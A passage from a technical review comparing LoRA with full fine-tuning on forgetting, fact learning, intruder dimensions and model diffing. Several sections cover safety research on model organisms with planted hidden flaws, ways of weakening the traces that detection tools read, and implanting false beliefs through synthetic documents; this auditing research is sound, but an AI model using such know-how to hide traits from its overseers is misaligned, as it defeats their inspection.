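| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |

Shrinking the intruders mildly, with λ = 0.7, reduced forgetting by between 4% and 33% across the 12 adapters in the paper's tables, while accuracy changed by between −2.7% and +1.3%. Stronger shrinking sometimes badly damaged the new skill, especially at low rank, so some intruders carry part of what the model learned. Strengthening the intruders, with λ above 1, increased forgetting.

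As a control, the team shrank original singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting got worse, so weakening just any strong direction doesn't help. But the control is lenient, because shrinking an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning, while shrinking an original vector damages part of the pretrained model. The two should therefore have opposite effects on old abilities. A stricter control would compare shrinking intruders with shrinking other parts of the update of the same size.

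The order of the two methods reversed when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row. LoRA at every rank lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Before testing on any task, the team retrained the small classifier at the end of the network so that the test measured what the rest of the model retained. They had merged each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task, and each task had added its own intruders. They suggest keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them.

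After a single task, full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than LoRA, yet it produces almost no intruders. Intruders can account for much of the forgetting in LoRA models, but forgetting under full fine-tuning must have another cause, which these results don't identify. Developers therefore can't use the number of intruders to predict which method will cause less forgetting.

### Why LoRA creates intruders

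An update creates an intruder when it adds a large enough component in a direction far from the original matrix's strong singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues illustrate this by adding λvvᵀ to a matrix, where v is a random vector. If λ exceeds the matrix's largest singular value, they expect v to appear as a new strong singular vector. LoRA's product form probably adds to the effect, because multiplying two trained matrices, B and A, exaggerates the differences among their singular values. When the team froze A with all its singular values equal to 1 and trained only B, the number of strong intruders fell sharply.

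Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update has to be. They multiply a finished adapter by a factor s and predict that an intruder appears at

s* = θ / (γσ₁),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA, γ is the multiplier (α/r in ordinary LoRA), and θ is a critical strength computed from the singular values of the original matrix. If s* is below 1, the adapter has already crossed the threshold at its normal strength. Across 18 adapters and 9,840 tests on individual matrices, the prediction came within a factor of two of the true threshold 82% of the time. That alone isn't impressive, because guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices does equally well. But the guess requires measuring the thresholds first, and it can't identify which matrices will have intruders.

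Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same data and number of steps as LoRA, spread its updates over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest new direction typically had less than a hundredth of the critical strength, and at most 0.5% of matrices had intruders. LoRA puts a comparable amount of change into at most r directions, where r is its rank, so it can exceed the critical strength when full fine-tuning does not.

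Xie and Alanwar then ran a more tightly controlled test on a rank-256 adapter for the model Mistral-7B. They doubled the strength of the update only in the matrices that their formula placed above the threshold. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 4.9 to 9,340 on ordinary text. When they put the same total amount of change into the other matrices, it rose only to 39. The gap was much smaller in Qwen and Llama, where crossing the threshold caused about 1.5 times as much damage. These results support a causal role for intruders, though the two groups of matrices may differ in other ways.

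Training strength also had a large effect. Halving the learning rate for the same Mistral adapter cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. Fine-tuning then raised perplexity by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. The base model mattered too, since OLMo-2 had no intruders when trained with the same standard recipe. Most of these configurations were trained only once, but the differences between them are a reason not to treat one LoRA model as typical of LoRA.

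### Comparing activations before and after training

Weights are hard to read directly, so researchers also compare what the two versions of a model compute from the same text. This is part of model diffing. If h_base is the list of activations at some layer and position in the original model, and h_tuned is the list at the same place in the fine-tuned one, the activation difference is

δ = h_tuned − h_base.

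Averaging δ over many unrelated texts leaves whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the subject.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 33 models with known planted traits. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a word in a game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The team ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original, then averaged the activation differences at the first five positions in the middle layer.

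They read the averages in two ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the difference into a neutral prompt and records which words the model then gives high probability. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning data. The second, steering, adds a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activations while it writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered cat model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

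An AI agent that saw these results and could ask each model five questions identified at least the broad training goal for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no activation differences did so for 39%.

One experiment tested what the trace does by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three fine-tuned models tested then predicted their training data less well, and two of them predicted unrelated text better. The trace thus looks like a form of overfitting, because every training example shares a subject and the model lowers its loss by always favoring that subject. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace.

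Most of the 33 models were LoRA models, but three small ones were retrained with full fine-tuning on three sets of false facts. Both methods left clear traces, and those from full fine-tuning were slightly stronger. This is weak evidence of a difference between the methods, because the stronger traces could reflect stronger training. The presence of traces after full fine-tuning does show that LoRA is not the reason they exist.

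### Crosscoders

An average difference can miss changes that appear only in some contexts. Researchers can look for these changes with a crosscoder, a small network that converts the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text into one long list of shared features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then rebuilds each model's activations from those features with a separate decoder. If a feature helps rebuild the fine-tuned model's activations but contributes nothing to the original's, fine-tuning may have created it.

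*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) sorts features by the relative size of their two decoder vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1. It calls features above 0.9 "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared". It found that most of the chat-only features from a standard crosscoder were suspect, because the base model may contain the same information and the crosscoder may rebuild it from other features.

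*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that after narrow fine-tuning, a crosscoder's few active slots go almost entirely to features that both models share, because those explain most of the activations. The small changes from fine-tuning are then lost. Delta-Crosscoder reserves part of the code for differences and adds a training penalty for failing to reconstruct them. A feature's label is still only a hypothesis about behavior. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different developers, checks relevant features by steering with them.

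These papers are about comparing two models, and none of their results shows a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Researchers could use the same tools to test for a difference by training a crosscoder on a LoRA model and a fully tuned model that had learned the same trait.

### LoRA as an added vector

A steering vector changes a model's behavior without changing its weight matrices. If a layer turns its input h into Wh + b, where b is a fixed list of numbers, then adding a steering vector v, scaled by a number m, makes the output Wh + b + mv. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is the same as adding mv to b.

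A rank-1 adapter does something similar. Its A has one row, so Ah is a single number, and the adapter adds B times that number. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes such an adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. Higher-rank adapters can add different directions for different inputs, but training may not use this freedom.

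*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined LoRA adapters in models that had drawn general conclusions from narrow training data. It recorded the vector that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so they lay along almost the same line. Their length and sign could still vary with the input, so the adapter didn't necessarily add the same vector everywhere. These measurements cover only LoRA, so we can't tell from them whether full fine-tuning has a similar effect.

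*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared steering vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Trained steering vectors achieved gains close to those of full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and occasionally larger ones. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. A simple added vector can therefore be enough even where full fine-tuning could change much more. This suggests that how simple the change can be depends partly on the task, although the comparison covers only mathematical accuracy.

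### From structure to behavior

Two models can differ internally and still behave alike, because the same trait can have several internal causes and a large change in the weights may hardly affect what the model writes. To show that an internal difference affects behavior, an experimenter has to alter the structure and see whether the behavior changes. Experiments that shrink intruders have shown this for forgetting, and experiments that replace activations along δ have shown it for the traces of narrow training.

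Both interventions were scored mainly on loss and task accuracy, so they don't show whether intruders affect refusal, honesty or flattery. An experiment could test this by teaching a LoRA model and a fully tuned model the same trait to the same degree, then shrinking the LoRA model's intruders and checking whether its side effects become more like the other model's. Until someone does this, intruders are only a reason to suspect that the two methods affect these traits differently.

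### Research models with planted traits

Safety researchers often train a model to have a known flaw, such as a hidden bias, and then test whether their tools can find it. They call these models "model organisms" and frequently build them with LoRA. The results are useful only if the planted flaws resemble those that might arise in ordinary training.

Using LoRA to plant traits in models could make those models unrepresentative in at least two ways. A tool that searches the weights for intruder dimensions might work well on models trained with LoRA but fail on fully fine-tuned ones. And if researchers plant a trait with a rank-1 adapter on one matrix, they learn nothing new by finding that the adapter acts along a single direction, because every rank-1 adapter does. Studies that track misalignment as movement along a persona direction need to account for this.

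Choices other than the update method can also affect how easily tools detect a trained behavior. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) used only full fine-tuning to build 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, but how easily tools could detect the quirk still varied widely with the training objective, the data and the base model.

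One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On average, it led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% in models for which the team had mixed the quirk into an original stage of post-training. Models from realistic training may be much harder to inspect than the usual test cases, whichever update method their developers use.

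Szablewski and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data, a popular way to weaken the readable traces, did not consistently make quirks harder for the oracle to detect. With equal parts of quirk data and unrelated data, quirks were clearly harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that adding unrelated text greatly weakened the traces, though it sometimes also weakened the planted belief.

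The training objective can also change a LoRA model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published LoRA models with a hidden decision rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The models had learned from example answers, and their general chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score. Retraining them with LoRA on pairs of better and worse answers restored much of the lost quality.

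They also recommend blending a finished model with its original:

(1 − q)W + q(W + ΔW) = W + qΔW.

With LoRA, blending only requires multiplying α by q. According to Xie and Alanwar's formula, this also weakens the adapter relative to the intruder threshold. Blending may weaken the planted trait too, so researchers have to measure the trait again afterward. For a test case that doesn't depend on LoRA, they would also need to plant the same trait by full fine-tuning, match how often the two models show it, and check that their tool works on both.

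## Knowledge lost and knowledge gained

Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities, and it can teach the model new facts. LoRA has a reputation for forgetting less and learning less than full fine-tuning. Whether it does either depends heavily on the training setup.

### The original comparison

The reputation comes largely from the experiments in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics with both low-rank and full-parameter fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematical ones, and went through the data up to 16 times. The adapters had ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

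The table gives two scores as percentages. One measures the new skill, using either HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, or the math word problems of GSM8K. The other measures old abilities and is the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and grade-school science, so a higher score means less forgetting.

| Training | Score | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full |
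|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| | Old abilities | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Raw mathematics, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| | Old abilities | 63.7 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Programming questions, 4 passes | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| | Old abilities | 65.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
| Mathematical questions, 4 passes | GSM8K | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
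| | Old abilities | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 59.0 |

On programming questions, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning, even when it had learned as much. The rank-256 adapter scored 49.8% on HumanEval after four passes, while full fine-tuning needed eight passes to reach 49.7%. By then, full fine-tuning's score for old abilities had fallen to 44.6%, compared with 63.1% for the adapter. On mathematical questions, full fine-tuning did slightly better. After two passes, it scored 64.1% on GSM8K and 59.9% on old abilities. The rank-256 adapter had the same score for old abilities after four passes, but scored 62.5% on GSM8K.

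A model that changes less tends to forget less, so Biderman and colleagues asked whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning for the same amount of learning. LoRA seemed to offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, but full fine-tuning seemed better for mathematics.

On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of conversations, science problems and code, whether full fine-tuning or LoRA preserved more of the model's old abilities depended on how long training lasted. After two passes through the data, the fully fine-tuned model had kept slightly more (66.0%) than the LoRA models (64.9% to 65.3%). After six passes, it had kept the least (62.1%, against 62.9% to 65.7% for the LoRA models).

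Biderman and colleagues searched for each method's best learning rate on the instruction datasets and found that LoRA's was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. But in continued pretraining on code, they used 10⁻⁵ for both methods. This makes the results for raw code somewhat uncertain, because the LoRA models may have trained less effectively, which would reduce both learning and forgetting.

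### Lowering the learning rate

The best learning rate for acquiring a new skill may not be the best choice when old abilities also matter. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) plotted learning against forgetting for every run in a search over learning rates, including checkpoints from partway through training. They trained GPT-2-small on mathematics, code or general instructions. For every LoRA checkpoint, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off in Llama-2-7B after one pass through the mathematical questions that Biderman and colleagues had used. When Liu and colleagues kept only the runs at the learning rate that was best for learning, they reproduced the earlier result, in which LoRA learned less and forgot less.

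In GPT-2, higher-rank adapters generally had better trade-offs than lower-rank ones. One would expect the opposite if low rank itself protected old knowledge.

These experiments don't settle the matter for code in larger models. The Llama experiment covered only mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had a slight lead, while LoRA's 18-point advantage in old abilities came from code. Liu and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning forgets least with the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) used in pretraining, which was AdamW for Llama 2. Biderman and colleagues used Lion instead, but Liu and colleagues place it in the same family as AdamW, so the difference in optimizers probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

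*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the learning rate, because all the models reached the same loss on the new task. The small models (6 million parameters) learned English first and then Spanish. Those fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English, though the benefit shrank as the rate fell further. Models trained at a high rate forgot much less when the researchers replayed old material during training.

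Less forgetting can also come with less learning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a BERT model learned several classification tasks in turn. It lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA. Yet full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA model must have learned the tasks less well initially.

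LoRA compares well with other adapters. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tuned the learning rate separately for six adapter methods and used three seeds for each. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently while still learning competitively. They did not include full fine-tuning.

On this evidence, LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when each method uses the learning rate that teaches the new material best. Many people choose learning rates this way, so the advantage can matter in practice. But at least in mathematics, developers can limit forgetting just as much with full fine-tuning by lowering its learning rate.

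### A regression after reinforcement learning

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a much sharper loss. Verma trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then tested it on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. The original model scored 45.8%. It scored 22.2% after full fine-tuning and 46.7% after LoRA, the latter within the noise of the original score. Each figure averages three or four runs, and the 95% interval for the fully fine-tuned model was about ±3.3 points.

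The fully fine-tuned model gained little to offset what it lost. Its single-attempt success rate rose by only 2.1 points on 30 problems of the kind it had trained on.

Verma also found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, relative to the size of the original weights. LoRA did not change the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, or the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. Full fine-tuning changed both, and Verma thinks these changes damaged the model's thinking mode.

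That explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison isn't well matched. The measurements of weight movement come from a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps of LoRA and a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full fine-tuning. In the AIME comparison, both models had 14 billion parameters, but full fine-tuning again had twice as many steps. LoRA also used a model with weights compressed to 4 bits. A direct test would repeat full fine-tuning with the embedding and output layers frozen, which should remove most of the regression if Verma is right.

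LoRA usually leaves those layers unchanged, but Biderman and colleagues note that developers can train them alongside the adapter, contrary to Verma's claim that LoRA cannot change them. This adds about 200 million trainable parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the layers then need their own learning rates, typically 2 to 10 times lower than the adapter's. Training them also removes any protection that came from leaving them unchanged.

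A fall in a test score also doesn't prove that training has erased an ability. Verma warns that a checkpoint that looks damaged in thinking mode can look healthy outside it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in small models that learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on text that didn't use some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using those rules, but information about them remained in the activations until much later in fine-tuning.

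### Is it rank, or how far behavior moves?

Low rank is the obvious explanation for LoRA's milder forgetting, but *RL's Razor* offers another possible explanation, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. Its experiments compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and dozens of settings for each method. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities and had a lower KL divergence from the original model. Across the language models, a curve fitted to KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

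The reason two equally accurate models can differ in KL divergence is easiest to see in the paper's toy task. A small network looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit is correct. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Here are two ways it could become 99% accurate on that picture:

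- It gives each of the five even digits 0.198 and each odd digit 0.002. The KL divergence from its starting point is about 1.6.
- It gives the digit 0 a probability of 0.982 and every other digit 0.002. The divergence is about 3.3.

Supervised labels that always use 0 for even numbers push the network toward the second solution. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so the network can stay closer to the first. In the toy experiments, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. When the researchers chose supervised labels to minimize the divergence, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

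Another experiment on the science questions compared four training methods. The two that trained the model on its own answers changed it less and preserved more of its old abilities, whether or not the model also learned from wrong answers. Training a model on its own answers mostly makes it favor things it was already fairly likely to write.

*RL's Razor* reports no LoRA runs, and its weight updates all had full rank. Its results show that forgetting can vary greatly while rank stays the same, but not whether low rank reduces forgetting.

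Other experiments give reason to doubt that rank is the main cause. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when the old and new tasks were very different. On more realistic benchmarks, forgetting did vary across ranks, with a standard deviation of 10% to 19% of the average. The training data had a much larger effect in *When to Adapt* (2026). A rank-64 adapter trained on medical exam questions kept 95% of a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a Python test. With the same rank and seed, training on news articles cut that score from 66.8% to 39.4%. Rank still had some effect, since rank-32 adapters consistently forgot less than rank-64 ones.

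A simple approximation from Liu and colleagues shows why rank alone can't determine forgetting. At the end of pretraining, the model is near a minimum of its loss, so small weight changes have almost no first-order effect on it. With some simplifying assumptions about the second-order effect, the damage from updating one matrix is

increase in loss on old text ∝ average of ‖ΔW x‖²,

where x is the input that the matrix receives when the model reads old text. For a rank-1 update ΔW = σuvᵀ, with u of length 1, this becomes σ² times the average of (v·x)². The update does almost no damage if old inputs have little component along v, and a great deal if they often point that way. Its rank is 1 in both cases. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* puts a similar idea into practice. The method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalizes adapter changes that matter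 most for old abilities, and it reduced LoRA's forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points in one experiment.

KL divergence could explain some of the LoRA results that rank can't. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA at a high learning rate can forget more than full fine-tuning, and a high rate would plausibly move the model's behavior further at the same rank. Biderman and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned model wrote fewer distinct solutions to programming problems than the original model did, with the LoRA model in between. This suggests that LoRA kept the model's behavior closer to its starting point, which fits its milder forgetting on code.

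However, the support is indirect. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would account for only about 27% of the variation. Verma's regression is also hard to explain with the theory, because it followed reinforcement learning, which should have moved the model relatively little. And KL divergence measured on the new task can't detect a change that appears only on other prompts.

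KL divergence therefore looks like a better explanation of forgetting than rank, though nobody seems to have tested it on both update methods together. Researchers could do this by training many LoRA and fully fine-tuned models on the same data and plotting forgetting against KL divergence. If all the models fell on one curve, rank would matter only through its effect on how much fine-tuning changes behavior. If LoRA models still forgot less at the same divergence, low rank would protect old abilities in some other way.

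### How much an adapter can hold

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much new information an adapter can store. They trained it on random sequences because the model couldn't already predict them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits the model would need to encode each sequence, and counted any reduction from 704 as memorized information. They kept adding sequences until the total amount memorized stopped rising.

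Most of the tests used a model with 2.2 million parameters, small enough to train for 256,000 steps. The last column is the product of the first two.

| What training changed | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 | 8.7 million |
| Rank-16 adapters, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 | 670,000 |
| Rank-5 adapters, feed-forward only | 38,000 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
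| Rank-8 adapters, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| Rank-1 adapters, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 | 29,000 |

A large adapter uses its parameters almost as efficiently as full fine-tuning, but it has far fewer of them. Feed-forward adapters stored about 50% more information per parameter than attention adapters of nearly the same size. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the difference was more than fourfold.

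A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million parameters and stored about 2 bits in each, or 2.3 million bits in total, and the amount was still rising when training stopped. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a rough ceiling for this adapter is 230,000 such facts. A useful fact probably takes more bits, because the model has to recognize the question in many wordings.

The training signal also affects what a model stores. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to do three-digit addition, once with supervised examples and once with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to its examples as reinforcement learning did. When they planted two-digit secrets in some training records, the supervised adapter stored 92% of the secret information and the reinforcement learning adapter stored none.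 During reinforcement learning, the model rarely guessed a secret, so it rarely received a reward for one. A developer who wants to add facts therefore can't rely on rewards alone, whatever the rank.

### Why facts are harder to teach than tone

A model may not learn to use a fact even when it has room to store it. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) used LoRA to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro either a tone or new facts. They trained models to chat in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched 96.3% of the answers to the right tone. In a separate experiment, they trained models on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports in 2024, after Gemini's training data ended. Those models correctly answered only 11% of questions about the articles. A typical question asked for the heat index recorded in one Philippine town on a particular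 day.

Zhao and colleagues think it is misleading to conclude from this gap that fine-tuning is good for style and bad for knowledge, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. They estimate that learning a tone takes only about 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. The tone models also trained on conversations and were tested on the same kind of prompt, whereas the Wikipedia models trained on articles and were tested on exam questions.

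About 4,000 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash varied the number and type of facts, their subject, the format of the training data and the type of test to separate the effects of these factors. Question-and-answer pairs were among the best formats, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst. Numbers were harder to teach than categories. Even when models could state a fact directly, they often failed to use it as a step in longer reasoning. Facts about real things were not much harder to teach than facts about a character the model was supposed to play.

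If an adapter trained on articles learns few facts, the cause may be the article format, and full fine-tuning could fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues did not report a comparison with full fine-tuning for the tone and Wikipedia experiments, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty comes from LoRA.

### What new facts cost

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) treats a fact as a question and its answer, and counts the fact as known if the model answers correctly. With this definition, researchers can count both the facts that training adds and those it displaces.

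*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports how many questions models learned and forgot under both methods. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, medicine, science and common sense. The table shows the counts for each model.

| Benchmark | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgot, full | Forgot, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
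| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

LoRA gave no overall protection against forgetting compared with full fine-tuning. The comparison is informative because the models learned almost exactly the same number of answers. Such a comparison would normally be unfair, since both methods used the same learning rate and LoRA was applied only to the attention matrices. The experiment tested only one small model and one LoRA rank, 16.

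*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found severe forgetting under both full fine-tuning and LoRA with better-tuned settings. The researchers chose the best learning rate for full fine-tuning and the best rank and α for LoRA, which had adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. As the models learned single facts, they became much worse at answering other factual questions and at grade-school mathematics. A third method, which updates only selected parts of a memory layer, taught the model more of the new facts and caused much less forgetting. Training fewer parameters may therefore help less than choosing parameters that the old knowledge doesn't depend on.

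### Implanting beliefs

Some planted traits that safety researchers study are false beliefs. One way to implant a belief is to generate many documents, such as news reports and encyclopedia entries, that treat a claim as true, and then fine-tune the model on them. Minder and colleagues made their models with false facts this way.

Repetition is one likely reason that synthetic documents succeeded while Zhao and colleagues got poor results from articles. A set of synthetic documents can present the same claim in many wordings and settings, whereas a Wikipedia article may mention a detail only once. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such variation strongly affected how well models learned new facts, and they held it constant in their own experiments.

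No matched comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning for implanting beliefs seems to exist. The closest is a small test by Minder and colleagues, in which full fine-tuning left slightly stronger activation traces than LoRA. Those traces show how easily a tool could detect the training, not how firmly the model held the belief. To compare firmness, researchers would need to implant the same claim by both methods until the models affirmed it equally often. They could then check whether each model still relied on the claim in longer reasoning, kept it when a user argued against it, and answered correctly about related facts that the training should not have changed.

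## Style, factual accuracy and honesty

Developers often fine-tune a model to change how it talks and hope that its factual accuracy and honesty will stay the same. Experiments from 2024 suggested that LoRA mostly achieves this, while full fine-tuning also makes the model's answers less accurate. Later results on factual accuracy are less clear-cut, and there is almost no direct evidence about honesty.

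### Comparing answers token by token

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, used both methods to turn raw language models, mainly from the Llama 2 family, into assistants. Their training sets ranged from 1,000 to 326,000 examples of instructions with answers. To see what each method had changed, they borrowed a test from earlier research:

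1. The fine-tuned model answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position in the answer, the untuned model receives the same prompt and the answer so far.
3. The test ranks all possible next tokens by the probability that the untuned model gives them, and looks up the token that the fine-tuned model chose.
4. If that token ranks first, it counts as "unshifted". Second or third place counts as "marginal", and anything lower as "shifted".

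If the fine-tuned model continues an answer about tides with "typically", a word the untuned model would have ranked seventh at that point, the token is shifted.

LoRA shifted few tokens, mostly style words such as "typically" or words that open a sentence, such as "However". Full fine-tuning shifted many more, of all kinds. After LoRA, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions was high in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply. After full fine-tuning, it dropped much less, so the change ran through the whole answer.

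Even when few tokens shift, the untuned model could have given a very different answer on its own. The test always supplies the fine-tuned model's words up to each token, and a different opening can change the rest of the answer. Changing only the first few words of a reply might be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

Full fine-tuning also seemed to introduce wrong details from the training data. Human experts marked phrases in the answers that were false or unhelpful, then searched for training examples that could have supplied them. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to the training data after full fine-tuning, and 13.9% of 500 after LoRA. The source was usually an example about a similar idea. One answer about the largest and shortest words in English contained material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

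These percentages describe where the errors came from, not how many errors each model made. A LoRA model could make just as many mistakes without taking them from the new data. The experts also relied largely on judgment to link errors to particular examples. Retraining without the suspected examples would be a stronger test.

Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score answers from 1 to 5 on factuality and other qualities. LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples scored higher on factuality than fully fine-tuned models trained on 52,000 or 326,000. They also did better on medical questions than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 52,000 medical examples. Training the LoRA models on more data barely changed their scores. The researchers concluded that LoRA mainly teaches a model how to begin its sentences, while the content still comes from pretraining.

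The style of the training answers affected accuracy too. A model fully fine-tuned on a dataset of long, detailed answers invented facts to fill out its replies when it knew too little. Full fine-tuning on versions of those answers shortened by GPT-4 produced a more factual and helpful model, though its replies had less depth.

### The learning-rate problem

All these runs used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵. Because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, the LoRA models probably had too little training, the fully fine-tuned ones too much, or both. That could produce fewer shifted tokens and less borrowing in the LoRA models even if low rank itself had no effect. It could also explain their higher factuality scores, if this kind of training data tends to make answers less accurate.

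The result with 1,000 examples also comes from a much shorter training run. Each run made three passes through its data in batches of 32, which is about 94 steps for 1,000 examples and 30,600 for 326,000. The comparison therefore changes the method, the data and the length of training at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Weak training probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The shift under LoRA hardly grew with dataset size, even though the largest runs had 326 times as many steps as the smallest. The extra steps should have made up for at least part of a low learning rate.

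Researchers would need to apply the token test in a matched comparison to settle the question, and nobody seems to have done this. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites the smaller token shift as a general difference between the methods, but also cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. In the prompt-safety experiment by Alderete and colleagues, better learning rates were enough to eliminate the difference between the methods, though that experiment did not measure factuality.

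### When new facts displace old ones

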